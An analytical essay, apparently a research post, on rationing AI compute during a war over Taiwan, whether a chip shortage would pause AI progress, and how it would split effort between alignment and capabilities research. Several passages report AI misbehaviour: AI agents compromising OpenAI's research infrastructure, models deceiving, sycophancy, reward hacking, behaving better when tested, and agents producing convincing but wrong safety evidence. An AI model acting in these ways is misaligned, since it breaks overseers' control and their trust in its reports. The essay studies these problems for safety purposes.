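The Controlled Materials Plan dealt with this by rationing quantities. Every quarter, "claimant agencies" such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission estimated how much of each metal their programs needed, and the Office of Civilian Supply did the same for civilians. The War Production Board, which ran the industrial war effort, added up the requests and cut them to fit expected output. Each agency then divided its share among its main contractors, who passed some of it on to subcontractors. Mills gave precedence to orders that carried an allotment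 number, so an agency could no longer get more metal by declaring its work more urgent.

Nearly all military equipment needed at least one of the three metals, so the government could limit the size of the whole program by controlling the metals, without controlling every part that went into a tank. The government revived the plan for the Korean War. Controlling compute could limit the scale of AI development in the same way.

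### An example with 100 units of compute

As an invented example, suppose American data centers hold 100 units of compute when the war starts and about 100 a year later. By then the military, the intelligence agencies and cyber defenders want 30 units instead of 5, and everyone else still wants the other 95. Requests add up to 125 units, so the rule for allocating compute determines who gets less than they asked for.

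Under a strict priority list, officials fill each request completely before moving to the next. Under equal cuts, they fill requests from the military, cyber defense, hospitals, and banks in full, then cut all other requests by the same percentage.

| Use | Before the war | Wartime request | Strict priority list | Equal cuts after essential uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military and intelligence | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
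| Cyber defense | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hospitals and banks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Commercial services | 45 | 45 | 45 | 32.5 |
| Frontier training | 42 | 42 | 20 | 30.3 |
| Safety research | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 100 | 100 |

Essential uses take 35 units in both cases, leaving 65 for three other uses whose demand totals 90. Under the priority list, safety research is cut first and loses all its compute, frontier training loses more than half, and commercial services lose nothing. With equal cuts, each of the three loses about 28%.

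If the military wanted 40 units instead of 20, the priority list would still leave nothing for frontier training, while equal cuts would leave each of the three with half what it had before.

The order of the list is a political choice. Officials who saw frontier models as weapons might put training above commercial services, in which case training would keep all 42 units and commercial services would fall to 23. Safety research would still get nothing unless somebody moved it up or asked for a guaranteed share. It is last here because no agency is obviously responsible for requesting chips for it. Its whole request is 3 units, so a small guaranteed share would take little from other uses.

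If chips were rationed by price, labs with a lot of money could keep training and banks could keep their systems running, but hospitals and university researchers might be unable to afford them. Higher prices would not directly affect companies such as Google and Meta that use their own chips, although they would tempt those companies to rent some out.

### How compute differs from steel

Chips are easier to reassign than steel, which can't go into a tank once it has gone into a ship. The same chip can answer chatbot questions in the morning and analyze satellite images in the afternoon. Labs regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can pause a run and lose only a few hours of work. Officials could therefore revise compute allocations every day rather than every quarter, and mistakes would do less harm. But unused compute can't be stored, so large reserves for military emergencies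 would be wasteful unless others could use the chips until the military needed them.

The wartime planners also had to deal with thousands of factories, whereas a handful of companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, own most American AI compute. A set-aside might need only five or six orders, and these companies' systems already track who is using which chips.

The government might not need to compel companies to cooperate. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act would let companies work together on supply problems and "essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). He was talking about weapons suppliers, but cloud companies could use the same arrangement to compare spare capacity and divide up urgent military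 jobs. The agreements would remain available if most of the Act lapsed, because the section that allows them is one of the few that does not expire.

Chips are not fully interchangeable. Secret military work generally has to run in specially secured data centers, and software written for Nvidia's chips has to be changed to run on Google's. A large training run needs thousands of chips connected by a fast network, so chips scattered around the country may be much less useful for this than the same number in one place.

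It is also hard to check what compute is being used for. An inspector can count the tanks a factory makes, but somebody watching a data center may struggle to tell an experiment on making models more honest from one on making them more capable. Labs would have a reason to label other work as safety research if safety research had a protected share, and they would call their training runs military if military work came first. This would be ratings inflation again, and fixed quantities would only partly prevent it.

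Full allocation therefore seems unlikely in the first months of a war. The military would probably start with rated orders and voluntary agreements, because a few companies could supply 20 units out of 100. Allocation becomes more likely if the shortage lasts for years, or if so many agencies issue rated orders that the orders start to conflict.

### How China would allocate its chips

China would need less legal preparation. Its 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state requisition civilian property and direct companies once the country mobilizes. Informal pressure might be enough, since Chinese companies waited for Beijing's permission before buying Nvidia's H200 chips. State-owned telecom companies run many data centers, and most of the other large ones belong to a few companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, that can't safely defy the Communist Party.

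The government would probably supply the military and security services first, followed by essential industries and a few favored labs. Pooling the remaining chips could be difficult because Chinese data centers use both Nvidia and Huawei chips, which need different software.

China's bigger problem is its much smaller stock of compute, about 10% of the world's total against America's 72%. In the example, the American military and intelligence agencies take 20 of 100 American units, which is about 14% of the world's total and more than China has. Even 5 American units would be over a third of the Chinese stock. Unless the PLA used far less compute than its opponent, Chinese labs would face much deeper cuts than American ones.

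## Whether a shortage would amount to a pause

Some people who worry about AI want developers to stop building more powerful models for a while so that safety research can catch up. A war over Taiwan would leave labs short of chips for bigger models. Whether that would amount to a pause depends on how much labs can improve their models without new chips, and a lot of evidence on that came out in 2026.

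In an agreed pause, rival developers or their governments promise to stop together, on terms they settle beforehand. In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops and the others carry on. A pause forced by scarcity happens when developers want to build more capable models but can't get the chips. A slowdown, whatever its cause, means models keep improving but at a lower rate.

| | Agreed pause | Unilateral pause | Pause forced by scarcity | Slowdown |
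| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | Everyone who signs | The developer that stops | Everyone who needs new chips | Nobody |
| Whether outsiders can verify it | With inspections or shared data | Only if the developer lets them | Yes for new chips, hardly for the use of old ones | Partly, from released models |
| What ends it | The agreed terms, or cheating | The developer's own decision | The return of chip supply | Depends on the cause |
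| Whether the time goes to safety | The terms can require it | The developer decides | Nothing requires it | Nothing requires it |

A shortage would be easier to verify than an agreed pause. Fabs are huge and there are few of them, so neither country would have to trust the other's word that Taiwan's chips had stopped coming.

The main weakness of a shortage as a pause is that it would end when ships could reach Taiwan or new fabs opened, even if nobody had learned anything about controlling the next model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed a measure of AI progress that labs could use to set common limits. His counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. By contrast with a shortage, each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand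 and monitor AI behavior had reached a milestone.

### The argument that a shortage lowers risk

The argument for treating a shortage as a pause is that making AI more capable takes more and more compute, and a war would stop compute from growing while safety researchers carried on working. On this view, they would finish more safety work before anyone built a dangerous system than they would in peacetime. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts part of this argument, suggesting that the United States and China could significantly delay artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) if they sabotaged each other hard enough.

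The claim that compute would stop growing is fairly solid for the world as a whole, since a war might leave only 8–10% of the prewar chip supply. It is weaker for any one lab, because a lab could move chips from serving customers to training, or the government could pool several companies' chips in one project. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a 2025 forum post that models an invasion, assumes that pooling would immediately give the leading American lab 2.5 times as much compute.

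It isn't safe to assume that safety work would continue either. In the rationing example, a strict priority list left safety research with no compute at all. (The next section considers what researchers would choose to work on.)

The argument depends most on its first claim, that progress requires growing compute. If labs can get most of their gains from better software, a shortage would delay progress much less.

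### How much progress comes from software

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects several estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute required halves about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated gains of about threefold a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold.

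A small experiment points to a lower number. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of publicly known model designs and training datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is slightly less than doubling every year.

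Patel and Han think better designs helped mainly by stopping big training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which made larger amounts of compute usable. This benefit would be much smaller in a shortage. Better data would still help, although they suspect it matters less for large models than for the small ones they trained.

These results cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. Pachocki's measure, pretraining loss, covers only the first stage and is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

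OpenAI published the loss on its own code for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed these results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This looks like strong evidence for fast software progress, but loss also falls when a lab trains on more chips, and the published record doesn't separate the effect of better software from that of more chips. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's shows a matching acceleration.

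According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

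Software doesn't account for all of these gains. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, and OpenAI's total compute was growing several-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Labs have shown that they can make large gains without better pretraining, but not that they can do so without more chips.

### Whether AI researchers could replace missing chips

The other important evidence from 2026 is about AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's research work probably explained most of the speedup. METR observed no bottleneck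 that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

There are other explanations for the speedup. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips reduces AI's share of the speedup to less than half. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (thread begun in 2024), notes that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models had a similar one-time doubling when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's speedup might be the same effect arriving later. If either explanation is right, Anthropic's progress depends on chips more than METR's conclusions suggest.

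Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that makes it possible to estimate what a shortage would do:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose a lab's research compute would have grown 2.5-fold a year in peacetime, or 6.25-fold over two years, but a blockade holds it flat. Since 6.25^0.45 is about 2.3, the lab's software would after two years be improving at about 44% of its peacetime pace with the same research labor. To make up the difference, the lab would need about 4.5 times as much of that labor.

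It couldn't hire that many good researchers, but AI might supply the labor. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates very roughly that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers work as if they were ten times faster. A further 4.5-fold increase over two years is therefore conceivable, though the AI researchers would have to run on the same limited chips as the experiments.

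A harder limit might come from methods that only help at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements to pretraining were of this kind. In a hypothetical example from Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a lab uses its 2026 methods and three times its 2025 compute to train a model that would have needed ten times its 2025 compute with the old methods. The new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient, but with only the 2025 compute they might be just 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the real effect is probably small, because labs seem to compare new methods with fairly recent ones.

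### Existing chips may already be enough

A shortage can lower risk only if it begins before labs have enough chips to build a dangerous system, and it may already be too late for that. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost everything) within a year. This gives an upper bound on the risk from existing chips, because Anthropic's compute was growing during the acceleration she extrapolates.

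Davidson's post also considers what happens if compute stays fixed after AI takes over all the research. The outcome depends on r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort that produces it. If r is above 1, each improvement lets the same chips do enough extra research to produce a bigger improvement next time, so progress speeds up without new hardware. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than research speeds up, and progress gradually slows. Nobody outside the labs has good enough data to tell whether r is above or below 1.

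Some evidence suggests that chips aren't yet the main constraint. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because extra labor has already produced large gains. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. A blockade would make that more likely.

The 2025 forum post used a crude model to estimate the delay. It started from the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems that speed up research 150-fold appear in November 2027. It then assumed that Taiwan's chip industry was destroyed in November 2026, cutting American labs' supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18 while they kept the chips they had. If progress was proportional to compute, an American lab that pooled its rivals' chips with its own would reach the same point in late 2028, only about a year late despite the loss of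 over 90% of new chips. The Chinese lab would get there at the same time, so the Americans would have no lead to use for safety work.

### Hardware overhang

Some critics of pauses worry that AI ability may jump when a pause ends. If labs improve their software for years while chips are scarce, they build up a hardware overhang, because they can combine new chips with everything they learned during the shortage as soon as supply returns.

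Suppose a lab has 1 unit of chips throughout a two-year blockade and its software improves threefold a year. By the end its software is 9 times as good, so its effective compute is 9. If the blockade then lifts and its chips increase fivefold at once, its effective compute rises to 45. That is still below the 56 it would have reached without a blockade, but the speed of the jump is dangerous. The lab would make nearly ten months of peacetime progress in a single step, with no intermediate models for anyone to test.

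But the chips for the fivefold increase wouldn't exist, because TSMC didn't make them during the blockade and a fab can't make up two lost years of production in a month. Suppose the fabs go straight back to their prewar output, which added 0.6 units a year. A year later the lab has 1.6 units of chips and software 27 times as good as before the war, for an effective compute of about 43. That is almost as high as in the fivefold case, but getting there took a year, and the 4.8-fold growth in that year is less than the 7.5-fold growth of a normal peacetime year in this example. After an invasion, recovery would be slower still because new fabs would have to be built.

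A jump is more likely in a few cases. TSMC might keep making chips behind the blockade and store them, although it would need two years of imported materials to do so. At its prewar output, it would have 1.2 units stored, enough to more than double the lab's stock within weeks. The military might also return chips it had taken from the labs. And if governments rushed to build fabs at the start of the war, many could later open at about the same time.

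OpenAI may have already gone through something like an overhang. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026, just when its loss began to fall quickly. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from that period as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's view, OpenAI applied all that research at once to chips it had been accumulating. If so, the jump was real, but it needed both unused research and unused chips, and after a blockade labs would mostly have only the research.

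### A two-year blockade in which labs keep every chip

The hardest case for the forced-pause argument is probably a blockade that stops all new chips for two years but leaves existing ones in place. In this scenario, the military uses only its own computers, no chips wear out, and the labs' total stays at 1 instead of growing to 6.25.

The table shows how far the labs would get. The last column gives how long the same progress would have taken in peace. In the third row, software improves threefold a year in peace but slows in the blockade by the amount Greenblatt's formula gives, with no extra labor to compensate. In the last row, AI assistance doubles the usual pace of software progress, and the shortage doesn't reduce that pace.

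| Software progress | Effective compute after two years of blockade | After two years of peace | Equivalent peacetime progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold a year | 4 | 25 | 10 months |
| Threefold a year | 9 | 56 | 13 months |
| Threefold a year in peace, slower in the blockade | 4.5 | 56 | 9 months |
| Ninefold a year | 81 | 506 | 17 months |

On these assumptions, the blockade delays AI by between 7 and 15 months but doesn't pause it, since the labs' models get better throughout. The delay is shortest when software progress is fastest, which is also when safety researchers would most need the time. If r is above 1, the delay could be shorter than any in the table.

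A real stop would require the labs to lose chips they already had. Under the strict priority list in the rationing example, frontier training kept 20 of its 42 units. The labs would regain their prewar effective compute in about eight months if software improved threefold a year, or in about thirteen months if it improved twofold.

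## Whether scarcity would favor alignment or capabilities research

A delay of about a year would help safety only if people used it for safety work. Alignment research generally needs fewer chips than capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful), which gives it some advantage in a shortage. But that advantage is probably small, because AI agents, which also need chips, now do a lot of the work in both fields. Managers could easily cancel it by cutting alignment teams' share of the chips.

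Alignment's share of research can rise while the amount of alignment research falls. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and gives 10 to alignment. If a blockade cuts the total to 50 and the lab gives alignment 8, alignment's share rises from 10% to 16%, but its researchers have a fifth less compute.

Whether alignment research's share of compute matters more than the amount it gets depends on what sets the deadline. If a lab will build a dangerous system once it has done a certain amount of capabilities research, the ratio between the two fields matters. Halving the compute for both would make alignment research half as fast but give it twice as long, so the lab would have done the same amount of alignment work by the time it built the system. If something else sets the deadline, such as a rival that already has enough chips, the absolute amount matters, and any cut to alignment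 research means less of it gets done in time.

### How research depends on labor and compute

Economists often use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) to describe how output depends on two inputs. For AI research it looks like this:

R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is the amount of research a lab does, K is its compute for experiments, L is its research labor, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for any loss of compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research no matter how many researchers join. If σ is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to K^γ × L^(1−γ). Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress has this form, with a γ of 0.45.

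Take a lab where K and L both start at 1 and γ is 0.5, so R is also 1. Then halve its compute.

In the first case, σ is 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute fairly well. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.613, so halving compute while labor stays the same reduces research output to (0.5 × 0.5^0.613 + 0.5)^(1/0.613) = 0.73 of its original level. The lab could recover the lost 27% by adding 62% more labor. The extra people might choose experiments more carefully or try ideas on small models first.

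In the second case σ is 0 and researchers can't replace compute at all. Every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so R equals whichever input is smaller. R falls to 0.5, and hiring doesn't help because half the lab's existing researchers would already have nothing to run.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research with compute halved | Research with compute halved and labor doubled | Labor needed to get back to 1 |
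| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No amount is enough |

The first three rows are almost the same if labor doesn't change. The elasticity matters much more if the lab can add a lot of labor, for instance by running more AI agents, or if it loses far more than half its compute.

The weight on compute, γ, also matters, and alignment research could gain relative to capabilities research if its γ is lower. Suppose σ is 1, capabilities research has Greenblatt's γ of 0.45, and alignment research has a γ of 0.2 because it relies more on people. If each field loses half its compute, capabilities research falls by 27% and alignment research by 13%, so alignment research rises by about 19% relative to capabilities research. The 0.2 is a guess, and a higher value would shrink this relative gain.

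### Why the published estimates disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. The more strongly labs shifted toward compute in response, the more easily compute and researchers must substitute for each other. This method gave the 2.58 used in the first worked case.

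They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. This version replaces raw compute with research compute divided by the compute used to train frontier models. The estimate was now −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, as in the second case. The results differ because frontier models grew so fast that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though a single calculation got cheaper. Labs kept paying for these experiments as if they couldn't do without them.

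The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per lab per year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A constant error in this ratio would matter little, but a ratio that changed over time could invalidate either estimate. The assumption also looks far off for at least one lab. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a review that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The review calls the evidence on substitution between labor and compute inconclusive. It proposes that labs randomly vary how much of each their teams get, or ask managers how much faster they would go with twice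 as much of either, which would cost less.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts with estimates from other industries of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If σ were the same for AI research, with compute as the capital, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold on today's chips. Forethought finds such a low ceiling implausible because those researchers could shrink their experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early, and manufacturers don't have equivalent options. Its best guess corresponds to a σ between about 0.83 and 1.

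A value slightly below 1 seems the most reasonable for now, although it rests more on argument than on data. In the near-frontier version, the relevant input is research compute relative to the size of the largest models. If a wartime blockade froze both, researchers could run as many near-frontier experiments as in peacetime, when both would have grown. A shortage might then hurt capabilities research less than the halving examples suggest.

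### How much compute each kind of research needs

| Work | What it mainly needs | Whether small or old models will do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Thousands of connected chips for weeks, after many smaller trial runs | For early trials, though some methods help only at large scale |
| Reinforcement learning | Chips to generate many attempts at a task and to update the model | For testing methods, but weak models fail the hardest tasks every time |
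| Interpretability | A model's weights and a moderate amount of compute | Often, for developing methods |
| Evaluations | Running a model many times, sometimes for hours or days per task | For building a test, but not for judging a new model |
| Theory | People, and increasingly AI assistance | Much of it needs no experiments |
| Research by AI agents | Running strong models for long periods, plus their experiments | Weaker agents can do some of the work |

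Interpretability (the study of what a model's internal calculations mean) and most evaluations start with an already trained model. Both could continue during a blockade as long as researchers kept a small number of chips and access to the weights.

Some alignment work takes a lot of compute, though. Before a lab can release a model, it has to apply its alignment methods to that model and see whether they work. It also needs frontier models to study problems that barely exist in weaker ones, such as models behaving better when they recognize that they're being tested.

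A chip shortage might help safety research if it stopped the largest models from growing, because researchers could study the same generation for longer and their results wouldn't go out of date so quickly. Continued software progress would limit this benefit.

### What automated alignment researchers have done

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that alignment research can run on very little compute. In it, automated researchers built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten measurable problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

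For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, received a score, and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). They also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

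The agents tried about 1,600 methods, each taking half a chip-hour to train, for a total of around 800 chip-hours. All of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 could have supplied that in less than three seconds. This excludes the compute for testing the models and running the agents, but even so, a wartime official could give alignment work like this everything it needed and barely reduce the compute left for other uses.

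Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents had roughly 150 attempts per problem. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for a human, so it would still be much cheaper even if a shortage made AI ten times as expensive.

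Another Anthropic project cost more per hour but was still cheap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than they are. According to Anthropic, nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap on one dataset after 800 cumulative hours of research. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including training.

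These problems had a score to optimize, but many worrying alignment problems don't. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long and expensive runs to check a fix. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They also didn't check whether their fixes survive the heavy reinforcement learning that frontier labs do on other tasks.

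In the one attempt near the frontier, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap on the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is encouraging, but only a lab can run such an experiment, because outsiders don't have early versions of frontier models.

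Research that is hard to check also leaves more for humans to do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had compared. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn that agents could, without meaning to deceive anyone, produce convincing but wrong evidence that a model is safe. A lab that cut human review to save time in a war would be more likely to believe such evidence.

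### What happens when inference is rationed

The 19% gain depends on the assumption that a blockade can't affect labor. But AI agents' labor requires inference compute, the computing power for running finished models. If officials or managers ration it, both alignment and capabilities research lose labor.

OpenAI has published the most detail on how much its researchers use agents. Its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November follow-up with the same main title (2026) put the median at $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI had also said in July that the share of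 its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

To redo the earlier comparison with these numbers, suppose both fields use agents as heavily as OpenAI did in August, and an agent's workday is worth as much as a human's. Total labor is then 4.1 workdays for each human workday. Halving inference cuts it to 2.55, a loss of 38%. If experimental compute also halves, capabilities research falls by 44% and alignment research by 40%. Alignment's relative gain shrinks to about 6%, from 19% when all the labor was human.

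A day of an agent's work is probably worth less than a day of a human's. If it is worth a quarter as much, the relative gain is about 12%. Either way, alignment's advantage shrinks as both fields come to depend more on agents.

In October the agents finished without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to OpenAI, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models. That would be unfortunate for a lab in a shortage, because it would have fewer training runs to monitor and would badly want better serving code to get more out of its chips.

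Agents can also save compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models and human experts direct a separate coding agent's experiments on eight AI research tasks. Each attempt had one H100 chip and up to 40 hours of computing time. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. Taken at face value, that efficiency would more than offset halving a human expert team's experimental compute.

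However, the 40 hours didn't include the computing power that Opus 5.5 used to think, which rationed inference would limit. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, and capabilities research has more tasks like that than alignment research does. Some alignment work would still benefit, since one kind of task in the set was training models to resist adversarial prompts.

Outside researchers would be less protected from a compute shortage than researchers at labs. A lab can decide to keep its own agents running and serve fewer customers, while a university or nonprofit usually has to buy access at whatever price the lab charges.

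### What lab managers would choose

There is a reasonable case that managers would favor alignment. Without enough chips for a large training run, the people who normally work on one would be partly idle, and safety research might be the useful work they could do with the fewest chips. Some lab leaders also say they want more time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A shortage would slow OpenAI's rivals too, so the company would not lose ground to those that ignored his appeal.

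OpenAI has shown that it can quickly redirect chips to safety work. On July 20 it shut down part of its training system after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure. Until August 6, it used most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra, its most advanced class of models, to test safety and security improvements.

On August 7 OpenAI restricted Astra further because of its possible hacking abilities. The following week, chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59%, while chips assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses." It didn't report how much of this other work was safety research. Still, the episode suggests that unless someone reserves freed-up chips for alignment, researchers with other projects will use them within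 days.

A war would add to the pressure to do capabilities research. A lab short of both chips and revenue would value research that let it serve the same customers with 20% less compute, since it would help almost at once. Such research counts as capabilities work because a lab can use the savings to train a stronger model. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with limited access to the best chips, became known for its cheap training methods, the kind of work one would expect a shortage to encourage. The military would also want models that did its jobs better.

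Efficiency research is therefore the most likely to gain inside the labs. Alignment's share of compute might hold steady at a lab whose leaders protected it, but under ordinary commercial and military pressure it would probably fall. Guaranteeing alignment a small share, as suggested in the rationing example, could prevent this, but the guarantee would have to cover inference as well as experiments and include some access to frontier models.

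### Staff and visas

Alignment researchers were scarce before any war. Wen and colleagues describe human researchers as the bottleneck, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. A recession could ease this shortage if AI startups failed and some of their engineers retrained for safety research. Nonprofits could then hire people they could not have afforded in 2026, provided they still had money.

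Other moves would leave labs with fewer safety researchers. Military AI programs would recruit people who understand how models fail and how to break into them, and many of those people work on safety. Some safety researchers might also resign if their lab took on weapons work, leaving fewer people inside to object to risky decisions.

Immigration rules could do more lasting damage. Many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, a large number of them from China. In a war, Washington might cancel visas or bar Chinese citizens from work on frontier models. Alignment and capabilities research would both lose people, but alignment teams are smaller, so a few departures could end a line of research. The case of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen is often cited as a warning. The United States took away his security clearance in 1950 and in 1955 let him leave for China, where he led the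 missile program.

### Donated money in a recession

Research outside the labs depends heavily on a few donors, and much of their wealth is tied to AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of money, which Stan puts at $40 billion a year, depended on two companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, but employees of newly listed companies often have to wait months to sell their shares. A war in that period could wipe out much of the money before anyone donated it.

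In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on his draft reported that Claude's answer was 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. The question covers a crash from any cause. An attack on Taiwan would make one much more likely, because the labs' valuations assume that their computing power will keep growing.

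Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5% of its wealth each year. After an 80% crash, its annual giving would fall from $500 million to $100 million. If the price of compute had also tripled, its grants would buy about a fifteenth as much. Nonprofits with several years of cash could carry on for a while, but new groups would struggle to start.

Another comment in Chen's post suggests that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That could be true if the crash happened because investors had lost faith in the technology. The argument is much weaker in a war, because AI companies' shares could collapse while the chips already in their data centers kept training better models.

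## Government control of AI companies in wartime

A government that decides who gets chips already has a lot of power over AI labs. In a war over Taiwan, the US and Chinese governments would probably want more, including a say in which models a lab releases, what the armed forces can do with them, and what the lab works on next. The Pentagon and Anthropic already spent most of 2026 fighting over much of this.

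*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats seizing a company as the most extreme in a range of government controls. People often call all of these controls nationalization. The table orders the forms of control by what the state decides.

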